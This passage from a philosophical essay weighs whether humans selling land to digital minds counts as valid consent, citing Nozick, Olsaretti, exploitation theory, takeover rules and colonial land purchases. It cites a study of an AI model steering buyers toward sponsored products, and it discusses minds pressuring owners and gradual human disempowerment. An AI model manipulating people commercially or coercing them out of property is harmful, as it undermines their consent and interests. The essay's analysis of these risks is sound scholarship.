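Warning owners about the buyer's motives would be much easier to enforce, but it might do little good. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book. When an AI model tried to steer them towards sponsored books, 61.2 percent chose one, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used an ordinary search page. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the figure only to 55.5 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Although these people were buying something cheap rather than selling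 something valuable, a notice that "this buyer wants a low price" would probably not help an owner much either, because it would leave out facts that affect the property's value, such as those about substations.

A contract can protect the owner without anyone having to prove what the buyer knew. Land sales in England sometimes include an "overage" clause, which gives the seller a share of later increases in value. Suppose the owner sells for 120 plus half of any rise in the plot's market value over the next ten years. If the plot reaches 300, the owner gets another 90. A mind that expects no increase should agree, since it expects the clause to cost nothing. A refusal suggests that it expects the value to rise. The clause is harder to apply if the mind never resells the plot, because an assessor then has to estimate the increase without a resale price.

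### More bidders

Competition can protect owners who know nothing about bargaining. If two digital minds know about the substation, neither can get the plot for 120, because the other will offer more. The bidding will rise to about 300 or higher, even if the owner never learns about the substation.

Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that one extra bidder can be worth more to a seller than any amount of bargaining skill. Suppose a property is worth 100 to its owner, and each buyer's maximum bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 500. If the owner faces one buyer and has all the bargaining power, the best strategy is to insist on 300. Half of all buyers would pay that, so the owner's average gain is 100. With two buyers, the owner can hold an auction. The price stops rising when the bidder with the lower maximum drops out, at 233 on average, so the owner's average gain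 is 133.

Their theorem assumes that the bidders' values come from the same range, are independent, and are never below the seller's minimum. A single rich super-beneficiary doesn't fit this description. If its strongest rival would pay only 120, it wins the auction at 120, although it would have paid 400. The same happens if it is the only bidder that knows about the substation. If the bidders are copies of one mind, they may agree not to bid against each other. The owner can set a reserve price below which the plot won't sell, but to choose a good one, the owner has to know roughly what the bidders would pay, and the auction was supposed to make that unnecessary.

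### Time to reconsider

A cooling-off period lets someone cancel a deal within a certain time. Most such rules protect buyers. In the United States, for example, people have three business days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. But in California, a homeowner who faces foreclosure and sells to an investor can also usually cancel within five business days. Lawmakers could extend this right to any human who sells land to a digital mind.

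Five days would give an owner time to consult an agent or look for a better offer, but the buyer's influence might not wear off that quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but nobody measured the effect after only a few days. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to take a dollar instead of the book. Among those the AI had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

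The cancellation period would have to last until the news came out to protect an owner from the hidden substation, which in the example takes a year. The mind could hardly build servers on land that the owner might take back. Owners would also cancel whenever prices rose and keep the money whenever prices fell, so buyers would offer less for every plot, including those with no substation nearby.

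## When does a sale count as consent?

Under the purchase proposal, the owner's consent makes a transfer legitimate, but an owner can sign a contract without giving that kind of consent. For example, Taney might sign while drunk, and the owner who sold for 120 didn't know about the substation.

Contract law and medical ethics have broadly similar conditions for valid consent. The person has to understand the important facts, be competent to decide, and be free from threats. Some philosophers add that the person must have an acceptable alternative to agreeing. This condition is the most controversial, since very poor people often agree to things because they have no other way to live.

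Three sellers show how the conditions come apart. All of them are competent and know the relevant facts.

Nora has a spare field that is worth 100 to her and sells it to a digital mind for 250. If she had refused, she would still have the field and plenty to live on.

Omar has lost his job and is running out of food. He sells his house for 110 to a digital mind, the only buyer who can pay this week. Similar houses usually sell for 250.

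Ruth loves her house and would normally want at least 500 for it. A digital mind offers 250. The government has told her that if she refuses, it will seize the house for the mind and pay her 200, so she accepts.

Nora's sale meets all four conditions. Ruth sells because of a threat. Nobody has threatened Omar, but his only alternative is hunger, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes his sale involuntary. Their views are about human workers and traders, so applying them to digital buyers goes beyond what they wrote.

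### Did anyone violate the seller's rights?

Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person's options are limited. If nature limits the options, the choice is still voluntary, so someone who would rather fly unaided but can't still walks voluntarily. If other people limit the options, the choice is voluntary as long as those people had a right to act as they did.

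In Nozick's example, 26 women and 26 men all want to marry. Each sex agrees on how to rank the other, from A to Z and from A′ to Z′. A and A′ marry each other, so B and B′ lose their first choices and marry each other instead. This continues down the list until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but Nozick thinks they still marry voluntarily, because the others only exercised their right to choose. He says the same about a worker who must take a job or starve.

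On this view, Omar sells voluntarily if the employers who turned him down had a right to do so. It wouldn't matter if digital minds had taken every job he could do, provided they got those jobs by honest competition. Ruth doesn't sell voluntarily, because Nozick would deny that the government may seize her house for a private buyer.

But someone who thinks digital minds are justly owed most of the world's land might say that the government has the right to seize it. Under Nozick's test, Ruth's sale would then be voluntary, even though she signed only to avoid losing the house for even less money. So the test can't protect owners against people who reject their title to the land, because applying it requires first deciding who is entitled to the land.

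G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, attacked this feature of Nozick's account in 1977 with a story about two farmers. Fred fences off land that Victor has a legal right to cross, and Giles fences off land that William has been crossing only with Giles's permission. Victor and William both have to go another way. Nozick's account implies that Fred forces Victor to do this but Giles doesn't force William. Cohen replies that William has no more choice than Victor. He also points out that if rightful acts can't force anyone, a justly convicted prisoner isn't forced to stay in prison.

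Cohen seems right that hunger can force Omar to sell even if nobody has wronged him, but this doesn't yet show that anything is wrong with the sale. Similarly, William has to take the long way round, but he has no complaint against Giles.

In *Nozick on Property Rights*, Senter (1977) also objects that Nozick's test is circular. To know whether a choice was voluntary, we have to know whether anyone violated the chooser's rights. But those rights include a right against interference with voluntary action, so we first have to know what is voluntary. Nozick could perhaps avoid this circularity by starting from a fixed list of rights, such as rights against assault and theft. He would then need to know whether every earlier transfer of the land was also voluntary, which would be impossible to find out for most land.

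### Did the seller have an acceptable alternative?

In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), Serena Olsaretti criticised Nozick's definition, and she then developed a rival account. According to Bornschein's *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022), Olsaretti's account counts a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because they believe every alternative is unacceptable.

In this definition, "unacceptable" has an objective meaning. Going without food, water or shelter would qualify, but a millionaire who sells a field to buy a yacht they can't bear to live without still sells voluntarily. The seller's beliefs also matter, so Omar's sale could be non-voluntary if he didn't know that a nearby charity would have fed him. And the lack of acceptable alternatives has to be his reason for selling. If Omar had been planning to move to the coast anyway and would have sold even with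 plenty of food, he sells voluntarily.

Olsaretti therefore disagrees with Nozick about Omar, but her account doesn't clearly cover Ruth. If 200 would buy Ruth another decent house, losing this one might be acceptable by an objective standard of well-being, even if she minds very much.

| | Nozick | Olsaretti |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Omar | Voluntary if nobody violated his rights | Non-voluntary if he sells because of hunger |
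| Ruth | Non-voluntary if the government has no right to seize the house | Depends on how she could live on the compensation |

It would be sensible for a purchase scheme to apply both tests, since each can miss a problem that the other catches.

Even if Omar's sale is non-voluntary, Bornschein warns that refusing to enforce it would hurt the poor. Courts would also have to refuse to enforce any other contract that someone made because they had no acceptable alternative, including contracts between two very poor people. Lenders already charge poor borrowers in developing countries high interest, partly because contracts there are hard to enforce. A digital mind that couldn't rely on Omar's signature would buy from someone richer, leaving Omar with his house but no food.

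Olsaretti could answer that a forced choice isn't always unjust. The philosopher Gordon Barnes describes someone lost in the desert who has no real alternative to following a traveller out, though the traveller has done nothing wrong. Olsaretti agrees, but thinks it would be unjust for the traveller to demand ten years of work at subsistence wages, because the traveller would then be deliberately helping to force the choice. Bornschein doubts that the demand helps to force it, since being lost is what leaves the person without alternatives. But even if so, the traveller still chooses the terms. A mind that paid Omar 250 would resemble the traveller in Barnes's example, while one that paid 110 because he was hungry would be closer to the traveller who demands ten years of work.

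### A deal that helps both sides and is still unfair

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that exploitation doesn't have to leave its victim worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone selling water for $1,000 a bottle. The hiker is much better off paying than dying of thirst, but the seller still seems to take unfair advantage. Omar's sale has the same structure. He would have accepted 100 and the mind would have paid 400, so at a price of 110 he gains 10 and the mind gains 290.

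But the unequal gains can't be what makes such deals unfair. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9 percent of the surplus and would be the exploiter by that standard. Super-beneficiaries would also count as exploiters in nearly any purchase, even if they paid a very generous price, because they would get most of the well-being from it.

Wertheimer instead compares the price with what the thing would fetch in a competitive market where nobody exploited ignorance or desperation. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a port near famine than elsewhere, because that was the market price there, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. By this standard, Omar should get about 250, the usual price of a house like his, and the deal leaves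 him 140 worse off than a fair one would.

The standard is harder to apply when digital minds are new to the market. Omar's house might sell for 250 if only humans competed for it, but for close to 400 if several rich digital minds did. It isn't clear which of these markets to imagine when applying Wertheimer's test, though an owner who has only seen human buyers will probably think of the lower price.

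On Hillel Steiner's account, exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so it also matters how Omar became poor. If he lost his job through fair competition, a buyer who pays him 110 does not exploit him. Critics reply that demanding everything a stranded hiker owns in exchange for a rescue is exploitative, even if the hiker was stranded through poor planning. The critics seem right about the hiker, and Omar is even less responsible for his situation.

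Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone exploits another person only if they know, or should have known, that their gain wrongs that person. Many ordinary deals are slightly unfair without either side realising it. A digital mind that had studied every recorded land sale could hardly claim not to know that 110 was a low price.

### Should the law forbid the deal?

Suppose the digital mind had the right to ignore Omar. If it had, he would have gone hungry and nobody would have accused it of exploiting him. Buying the house for 110 makes them both better off. According to the "non-worseness claim", a deal like this can't be morally worse than no deal if both sides consent and nobody else suffers.

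Zwolinski (2009) uses the claim to defend price gouging, such as selling generators at very high prices after a disaster. He argues that price gouging is permissible even if the people who do it aren't virtuous. He also argues that critics have to compare market prices with a realistic alternative, and that the one his opponent Jeremy Snyder proposes would be less just. A ban on cheap house purchases needs the same comparison, because it wouldn't give Omar any food.

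Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, and Faraci notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019) that Wertheimer himself rejects it. If the claim is true and exploiting Omar is no worse than ignoring him, this may be because ignoring a hungry man is worse than people usually admit.

Faraci defends a middle position, that a deal can be wrong even though outsiders shouldn't prevent it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases of exploitation the consent is valid, so the deal may not be wrong. Faraci's position fits Omar's case better. The mind could easily have paid more and should have, but stopping the sale would punish Omar for the mind's behaviour.

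The case for regulating the price is better. If the law sets a minimum price of 250, the mind will still buy, because the house is worth 400 to it, and Omar will gain 150 instead of 10. But if the only buyer values the house at 200, the same law prevents the sale and leaves Omar hungry. A minimum price therefore helps desperate sellers only when buyers are willing to pay it, and the state may not know whether they are.

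Giving Omar money avoids this risk. Suppose he has 10 in savings and, as before, his well-being depends on the logarithm of his wealth plus a benefit from the house. His lowest acceptable price is then proportional to his savings. With savings of 10, he would accept 100. A gift of 40 would raise his savings to 50 and his lowest acceptable price to 500, so he would refuse even the mind's maximum offer of 400. His original price was low mainly because he was poor, not because he cared little for the house.

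### An offer with seizure behind it

Nora can refuse an offer and keep her field, but Ruth would probably lose her house if she refused. The mind's offer of 250 looks generous only compared with the 200 she would get after a seizure.

If the chance of seizure after a refusal is s, refusing is worth 500(1 − s) + 200s to Ruth on average, and she will accept any price above that.

| Chance of seizure | Lowest price Ruth accepts | Can the mind buy for 400 or less? |
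|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | No |
| 1 in 3 | 400 | Just |
| 1 in 2 | 350 | Yes |
| Certain | 200 | Yes |

Without a threat, Ruth keeps the house, which she values more than the mind does. A one-in-three chance of seizure is enough to make her sell it to the mind, which reduces total value by 100. The price she accepts no longer reflects what the house is worth to her, so the sale loses one of its main advantages over a taking.

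Development lenders already treat such sales as involuntary. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has rules for projects that displace people. *Performance Standard (PS) 5* (Baird and Singh, 2022) explains that a willing seller must know the implications of selling and have a genuine chance to refuse. A negotiated sale counts as involuntary if the buyer could fall back on expropriation, even if it never does. The company must then do more, such as pay enough to replace what people lose and help them restore their livelihoods. These rules would cover Ruth but probably not Omar, since nobody could have expropriated him.

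According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement*, the rules still encourage companies to negotiate to help avoid expropriation. This is reasonable, because Ruth is better off with 250 than with 200 and an eviction. But the Bank Information Center's *Civil Society Submission on IFC Performance Standard 5* (2026) objects that the standard requires no independent check on whether a project justifies expropriation. That gap would be dangerous in a state with a digital majority, which might declare every new data centre a public necessity.

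Courts might not help Ruth either. They often set aside contracts that people sign because of unlawful threats, but a threat to use a lawful power usually doesn't count. If a statute allows the seizure, her contract is probably valid.

A digital mind could create the same problem without the state's help. In the earlier calculation, a mind with a 90 percent chance of taking the plot successfully would pay no more than 100 for it. If the owner accepts because they expect the mind to take the plot otherwise, they haven't freely consented, even if the mind never voices a threat. Frightened owners may also sell to a powerful mind that would never steal. That mind can't rely on their consent until they have good reason to believe they can safely refuse.

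Keeping expropriation "only as a last resort" therefore affects every earlier negotiation. Full compensation would remove the pressure in theory, because Ruth would hold out for 500 if she expected 500 after a seizure. But the government doesn't know her figure, and if it promised everyone 500, a 50 percent chance of seizure would lead Nora to demand 300 for a field worth 100 to her. A better approach is to say in advance which public projects can use compulsory purchase, call those transfers takings, and rule out compulsory purchase for everything else. Owners outside those projects could then refuse an offer without wondering whether their property would be seized.

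### Refusal at any price

Some owners won't sell at all. If an owner turns down 400, then 4,000, then 4 million, they may be holding out for more, or their minimum may be higher still. But they may also think the property isn't the kind of thing one sells.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that being unwilling to trade a friendship for money is part of being a friend. People still move away from their friends for a better job, so this unwillingness doesn't mean a friendship is worth more than everything else. A family could refuse any sum for the land where their parents are buried and still emigrate. Their refusal shows that they reject the exchange, but it doesn't measure how much well-being they would lose without the land.

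The United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1877, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million, but the Sioux wanted the land back and have refused the money, which had grown with interest to more than $1 billion by the 2010s. Many Sioux are poor, so indifference to money doesn't explain their refusal. But accepting it could also have looked like agreeing that the taking was settled, so the refusal doesn't prove that no payment could have made up for the loss.

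If no payment could compensate an owner for losing their property, taking it can't be a Pareto improvement. It also fails the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winner couldn't compensate the loser even in principle. An assessor would have to decide which refusals reflected such a loss. A property rule makes that judgment unnecessary, because an owner can block the transfer by refusing, whatever the reason.

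### Things that should not be for sale

Some things might be wrong to sell even when the owner is willing. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin distinguishes property that is bound up with a person's identity from property that money can replace. A wedding ring is replaceable to a jeweller, who can buy another with the insurance money, but not to the person who wears it. Radin also argues that people should be able to give away some things, most clearly babies, but not sell them, because putting a price on them damages how we understand ourselves and each other.

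Radin's distinction supports stronger protection for Ruth's house than for Nora's field. It doesn't support a ban on selling houses, which people often do without harm to their identity. Omar faces what Radin calls a "double bind". Letting poor people sell something personal may degrade them, but forbidding the sale denies them money they badly need.

In a 2010 book, the philosopher Debra Satz considers the conditions of a market as well as what is sold. She calls a market "noxious" when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, when they are desperate, or when the results are extremely harmful to them or to society. Omar's sale raises concerns about desperation, and about harm if he ends up homeless. Nora's raises none of these concerns, though she would be more at risk if the buyer were much better informed. Satz doesn't think every noxious market should be illegal, because a ban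 can drive the market underground or leave the underlying poverty untouched.

The case for banning the sale of votes is stronger. If poor humans could sell their votes to digital minds, the buyers could gain control of the law that protects everyone's property, including that of people who never sold anything. The case for banning the sale of oneself into slavery is also stronger, because a person who does this can't refuse any later offer and so can no longer give consent.

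The law could limit the terms on which people sell their last home instead of banning the sale. In France, an elderly owner can sell a home *en viager*. The buyer usually pays a monthly sum and moves in only after the owner dies. Jeanne Calment sold her flat in Arles this way in 1965, when she was 90. When the buyer died 30 years later, he had paid more than twice what the flat was worth, and Calment was still alive. A digital mind that expected to exist for thousands of years could easily wait for Omar's house, and Omar would have both food and somewhere to live.

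### Sale and taking compared

The earlier example of two digital minds competing for a plot shows how the method of transfer affects total well-being. The human owner needs about 99 to part with the plot. The poor mind would benefit ten times as much as the rich one, but can bid at most 43.

| | Owner's consent | Pareto improvement | Change in total well-being if the rich mind gets the plot | Change if the poor mind gets it |
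|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Yes, if the conditions hold | Yes, if nobody else loses | +0.12 at a price of 140 | No sale, because it can't pay 99 |
| Compensated taking | No | Only if the owner gets at least 99 and nobody else loses | +0.07 with compensation of 60 | +0.29 with compensation of 40 |
| Uncompensated taking | No | No | +0.02 | +1.82 |

A signed contract doesn't guarantee the results in the first row. Omar's sale is a Pareto improvement, but his consent is doubtful. Ruth's sale isn't even a Pareto improvement, because she ends up with 250 instead of a house worth 500 to her.

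For the rich mind, the sale produces the most well-being of the three, because the money matters more to the owner than to the buyer. A taking with compensation of 140 would do equally well, so the two would differ only in the owner's consent. For the poor mind, taking the plot without payment does by far the most good. The figures don't include the fear that such takings would cause among other owners, which could outweigh the gain if they became common. But if a single taking could stay secret, a strict utilitarian would have to favour it. Anyone who still thinks it would be wrong has to give the owner's refusal weight apart from its effects on well-being.

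## What do many separate sales do to humans as a group?

A sale can meet every condition for valid consent and still harm people who took no part in it. One human selling a plot to a digital mind usually has a tiny effect on everyone else, but if millions sell, people who never sold anything may pay more for rent and electricity and may lose their say in how their region is run. Most of the tools for judging these effects come from work on human buyers, including corporate raiders and colonial governments.

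### Harm through prices and other harm

Suppose a tenant pays 30 a year in rent. Digital minds buy land nearby, and the rent rises to 60. The tenant has 30 less to spend, but the landlord has 30 more. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on outsiders that works through prices. They usually don't count it as inefficient, because what one person loses another gains. By contrast, if noise from cooling fans on the digital minds' land bothers the tenant as much as losing 30 would, nobody gains that 30. If quieter fans would cost only 10, the noise wastes 20.

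The rent increase can still matter morally. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the tenant's well-being falls by 0.56 when the amount left after rent drops from 70 to 40, while a landlord who goes from 1,000 to 1,030 gains only 0.03. The standard view about efficiency also assumes that people can insure against bad luck, but nobody can buy insurance at birth against digital minds wanting the land under their home. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price effects generally cause inefficiency when insurance and other markets are incomplete.

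Humans who keep some land are protected against rising land prices because their holdings gain value too. A family that sells loses this protection unless it invests the money well. Suppose it puts the 250 from its plot into a fund that returns 5 percent, and spends the 12.50 it earns each year. After 30 years the fund still holds 250. If land prices have risen by 3 percent a year, the plot now costs 607, and the children can't buy it back. To keep up, the family would have had to reinvest 60 percent of the fund's earnings each year, starting with 7.50 of the first 12.50. Parents can waste an inheritance even if they never sell to digital minds, but selling makes this easier because money is easier to spend than land.

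Sales can also transfer political influence to the buyers. In some Californian water districts, only landowners can vote, and they get votes according to the value of their land. The US Supreme Court upheld such a system in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), even though one company had enough votes to choose most of the board. A digital mind that bought enough valuable land in such a district could control the water supply of neighbours who had refused to sell. Those neighbours would be harmed through the buyer's votes rather than through prices, and their loss need not equal anyone's gain.

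### A race to sell

Suppose a holding is worth 100 to its owner if most other humans keep theirs, because there are still neighbours, schools and enough human landowners to defend their interests. If most others sell, it is worth only 40. A digital mind offers everyone 60.

| | Most others keep | Most others sell |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who keeps has | 100 | 40 |
| An owner who sells has | 60 | 60 |

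Each owner should do what they expect the others to do, so everyone refusing and everyone selling are both stable outcomes. In this example, owners should sell if they think there is less than a one-in-three chance that most others will keep their land. A rumour that others are selling could therefore start a race to sell, and everyone could end up accepting 60 for land they had valued at 100.

If the digital mind buys from all 100 owners and each holding is worth 80 to it, it pays 6,000 in total and gains 2,000. The owners lose 4,000, so the sales destroy 2,000 in value even though each owner chose sensibly given what the others did. This reverses the holdout problem, because the last owner has the weakest position.

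A higher price doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose 100 owners each hold a plot worth 100, and each sale lowers the value of every remaining plot by 0.60. The digital mind buys the plots one at a time at their current value, so the price falls from 100 for the first plot to about 41 for the last. It pays 7,030 in total for land that was worth 10,000 to its owners at the start. The first sale looks harmless to both parties but costs the other 99 owners a total of about 59.

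Company shareholders can face a harsher version of this. Suppose shares are worth 100 each if a company stays independent. A raider offers 90 each for 51 percent of them and plans to use its control to force out the remaining shareholders at 40. If everyone accepts, each sells about half their shares at each price and gets an average of 65.50 per share. Someone who refuses while the others accept gets 40. If the offer lapses unless it attracts 51 percent, shareholders who accept keep their shares when it fails, so small shareholders have no reason to refuse. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court described a two-stage bid for the oil company Unocal as a device to "stampede" shareholders into selling.

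British takeover rules reduce the pressure to sell early by requiring a successful bidder to keep its offer open for at least another 14 days. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk proposed letting shareholders vote on whether they want a takeover separately from deciding whether to sell if the takeover goes ahead. Either idea could work for land. If the digital mind had to keep offering 60 after most owners had sold, nobody would need to sell early out of fear. Each owner could wait, and would keep a holding worth 100 if the others waited too, so the mind would have to offer more than 100 to persuade them all.

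### How Māori owners came to sell

Something very like a race to sell took place in nineteenth-century New Zealand. Banner (2000) calculates in *Conquest by Contract* that the Māori owned over 60 million acres in 1800 and 7 million in 1911. The colonial government confiscated a few million acres after mid-century wars, but the British bought most of the rest. The Māori nevertheless ended the century almost as poor as peoples whose land colonists had simply taken.

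By the 1850s, many tribes on the North Island had agreed not to sell land, in what became known as the King movement. A sale needed rough agreement within a tribe, so a minority could block it. The Native Lands Act of 1865 changed this by letting any one member bring the tribe's land before a court, which then gave the members individual shares that they could sell.

In Banner's example, 500 people own a block of land. One is in debt and leases their share to a settler. Under English law, each share carries a right to use the whole block, so the settler's cattle graze all of it. The other 499 can put up with the cattle and get nothing, or sell. Each knows that somebody will probably give in, and so has a reason to sell before the others do. Between 1865 and 1899, about 11 million acres on the North Island passed from the Māori to the British through the Native Land Court.

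The rules about who could buy also cost the Māori a great deal of money. For most of the years from 1840 to 1865, only the government could legally buy their land. In the district of Hawke's Bay, it paid a little over six pence an acre between 1851 and 1862. Private buyers competed there from 1865 to 1873 and paid more than 13½ shillings an acre, about 27 times as much. The quality of the land and the dates differ, so the ban on competition may not explain the whole gap. But Banner makes a convincing case that sellers who knew little about prices received much less because there were no rival buyers.

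### Purchase and conquest in the United States

Native Americans also sold a lot of land. *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, a later book by the same legal historian, Banner, argues that neither simple coercion nor simple consent describes what happened. Oberly (2006), in a review of the same title, sets out the book's three periods. Until 1763, English law recognised Native Americans as full owners who could sell by contract to individual colonists. From then until around the War of 1812, only the Crown, and later the United States, could buy from them, and only from whole tribes. By 1823 American courts recognised only a right to occupy the land, though the government still expected tribes to give it up by treaty.

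Many early Native American sellers had good reasons to sell their land. They wanted European goods and allies, and epidemics had left some tribes with more land than they could use. By the 1760s, one colonial dealer complained that it was hard to get land from them "without paying too much for it". Independence then weakened their position, because the new governments answered to voters who wanted the land, and federal officials expected to raise money by reselling it to white farmers. The United States at first claimed that tribes which had sided with Britain had forfeited everything. Enforcing that claim would have meant constant war, so by the 1790s the government had gone back to buying land.

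In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades explains that the ban on private buyers kept prices low by preventing white Americans from bidding against each other. Prices also depended on what each side expected to happen if they fought. Kades argues that the colonists used whatever mix of trade and force cost them least, and would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper. Settlers helped weaken tribes without any battle by spreading disease and killing the game that people lived on.

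The historian Eric Foner, in the London Review of Books' *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2006), thinks Banner's book understates the role of war. Banner says that purchase accounted for much more land than conquest, but gives no figures. In 1794 an American army won the Battle of Fallen Timbers, and the defeated tribes then signed away most of Ohio for a fee. Foner calls such treaties a charade and concludes that it was "conquest all the same". This criticism seems right about the later sales, since a tribe that signed after losing a war was in much the same position as Ruth, who sold under threat of seizure. It is less persuasive about the early sales, when colonists often had to buy land because they were too weak to take it.

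The same change could harm humans. Digital minds might buy honestly while they are few, then become a majority and decide who may buy land and what owners may do with it. A law that made one digital agency the only buyer would lower prices without seizing any property.

But humans would start in a stronger position than the tribes did. Humans write the property law, know what a sale means, and can require digital buyers to compete, and no epidemic has emptied their land. These advantages are greatest at the beginning, so humans would need to make the rules while they still control the legislature.

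### What Nozick would forbid

Someone who cares only about whether each sale was just may see nothing wrong with the overall result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes Nozick's example of a million fans who each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, and Nozick asks how this could be unjust if the fans had a right to their money and chose to spend it that way. A defender of purchase could ask the same about a million humans who sell their plots.

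Even Nozick sets a limit, the Lockean proviso, which he adapts from John Locke. Nobody can acquire a permanent right to an unowned thing if losing the freedom to use it leaves others worse off than they would otherwise have been. The limit also applies to later sales of the thing. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* says that if nobody may claim all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy it all either. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, and the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

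Under Nozick's proviso, a digital mind that bought nearly all the farmland couldn't let landless humans starve or treat them as trespassers everywhere they went, even if every previous owner had sold willingly. But the proviso doesn't guarantee them anything like their present lives. Nozick compares their position with how they would live without private property, which he thinks is a very low standard. Suppose a human would have 10 in such a world and has 100 today. Purchases by digital minds that reduced this to 50 wouldn't violate the proviso, and if they reduced it to 5, the buyers could satisfy the proviso by paying 5 in compensation. Nozick accepts that *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* doesn't fully settle where the standard lies.

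He doesn't count harm from ordinary competition or from having fewer unowned things left to claim. So the tenant whose rent doubled would have no complaint unless they fell below the standard. A digital mind that arrived after humans had claimed all the land would also have no complaint, as long as it lived better than it would have without private property.

Nozick expected the limit almost never to apply, because the price of a scarce thing rises as one buyer acquires more of it. But he also imagines a buyer avoiding this by making secret offers to every owner at once. Digital minds could easily do that. If owners were racing to sell, the digital minds wouldn't need secrecy, because each purchase would make the remaining holdings worth less to their owners.

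### A small share of a much larger total

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave humans 0.01 percent of resources. How much that is depends on how much richer the world becomes. If total resources grew a millionfold, humans would have 100 times what all humans own today. If they grew 10,000-fold, humans would have as much as they do today, and if they grew 100-fold, a hundredth as much. Humans should therefore be careful not to sell and spend their way down to a tiny share before most of the growth has happened.

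More wealth wouldn't create more coastline, and an average could hide great differences between humans. Separate sales also wouldn't stop at 0.01 percent unless a law required it. Shulman and Bostrom think the main difficulty is keeping either side from trampling the other later. They consider the idea of creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to agree in this way, since many people would object to parents engineering their children's genes for the same purpose.

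Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that humans needn't always remain dominant. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans' share of wealth and power shrinks but they keep their legal rights. He compares the peaceful kind to what happened to European aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. They lost their dominance, but many became richer by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense.

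The comparison is reassuring for a human who sells land and buys shares in the companies that use it, but less so for someone who owned no land to begin with. The aristocrats also kept some political protection for a long time, since Britain's House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911. Barnett says that a future in which AIs stole everyone's wealth wouldn't count as peaceful, but people who have sold their land can become poor without any theft if the price of food keeps rising.

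### Could a peaceful decline become a dangerous one?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could gradually lose power even if no AI plans to take over. They think economies and governments serve humans partly because they depend on human work. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies. If AI does all this instead, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people.

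Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. Humans keep a lot of wealth in absolute terms but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a human with an income of 100 spends 20 on food, housing and heat, and 80 on everything else. AI cuts the cost of everything else from 80 to 8, but demand from digital minds raises the cost of food, housing and heat from 20 to 120. This human can no longer afford basic needs, even though the economy may be booming.

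Politics might not correct this, because economic power can buy influence over policy. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little financial reason to listen to citizens who pay almost no tax. If citizens ask it to limit land purchases, the buyers can afford to campaign against the limit. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

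*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, finds the economic argument unconvincing because humans will lose their wages but still own capital, which AI can invest for them. Competition between copies may push AI wages down to running costs, so that most income still goes to human owners. If AIs do earn more, humans can tax that income heavily. The reply therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of humans. It guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response.

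The argument about capital is strong as long as humans keep theirs. Selling at a fair price doesn't immediately reduce human capital, because the seller gets money of equal value, but what happens afterwards matters more. Suppose humans own 99 percent of all wealth and digital minds 1 percent, and everyone earns 5 percent a year. If humans spend all their returns and digital minds reinvest all of theirs, digital minds will own half after about 94 years. At 20 percent, it would take only about 25 years. Humans would have no less money, but they could easily lose a bidding war for land. Even by the reply's account, only a small fraction of humans own much capital, so the others would be in danger much sooner.

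A heavy tax on AI income would slow this down, but it would also take away the money digital minds were supposed to use to buy human property. The tax also depends on humans keeping political control, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt they can do.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. People who notice that they are losing their land may well stop selling it, or elect someone who bans the sales. Even humans who keep their land and shares would need the law to go on protecting them, and according to *Dos Capital*, it would be unwise to expect that after superintelligence.

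### Leases, trusts and limits on sales

Humans could rent land to digital minds instead of selling it. In the earlier example, where land prices rise by 3 percent a year and other investments return 5 percent, a fair rent for the plot worth 250 would start at about 5 a year. The family could get 12.50 from the fund, but with a lease it keeps the plot, and the other 7.50 comes as a rise in the plot's value. In effect, the family has to save that part of its return. Its children inherit the land, along with any votes that come with it.

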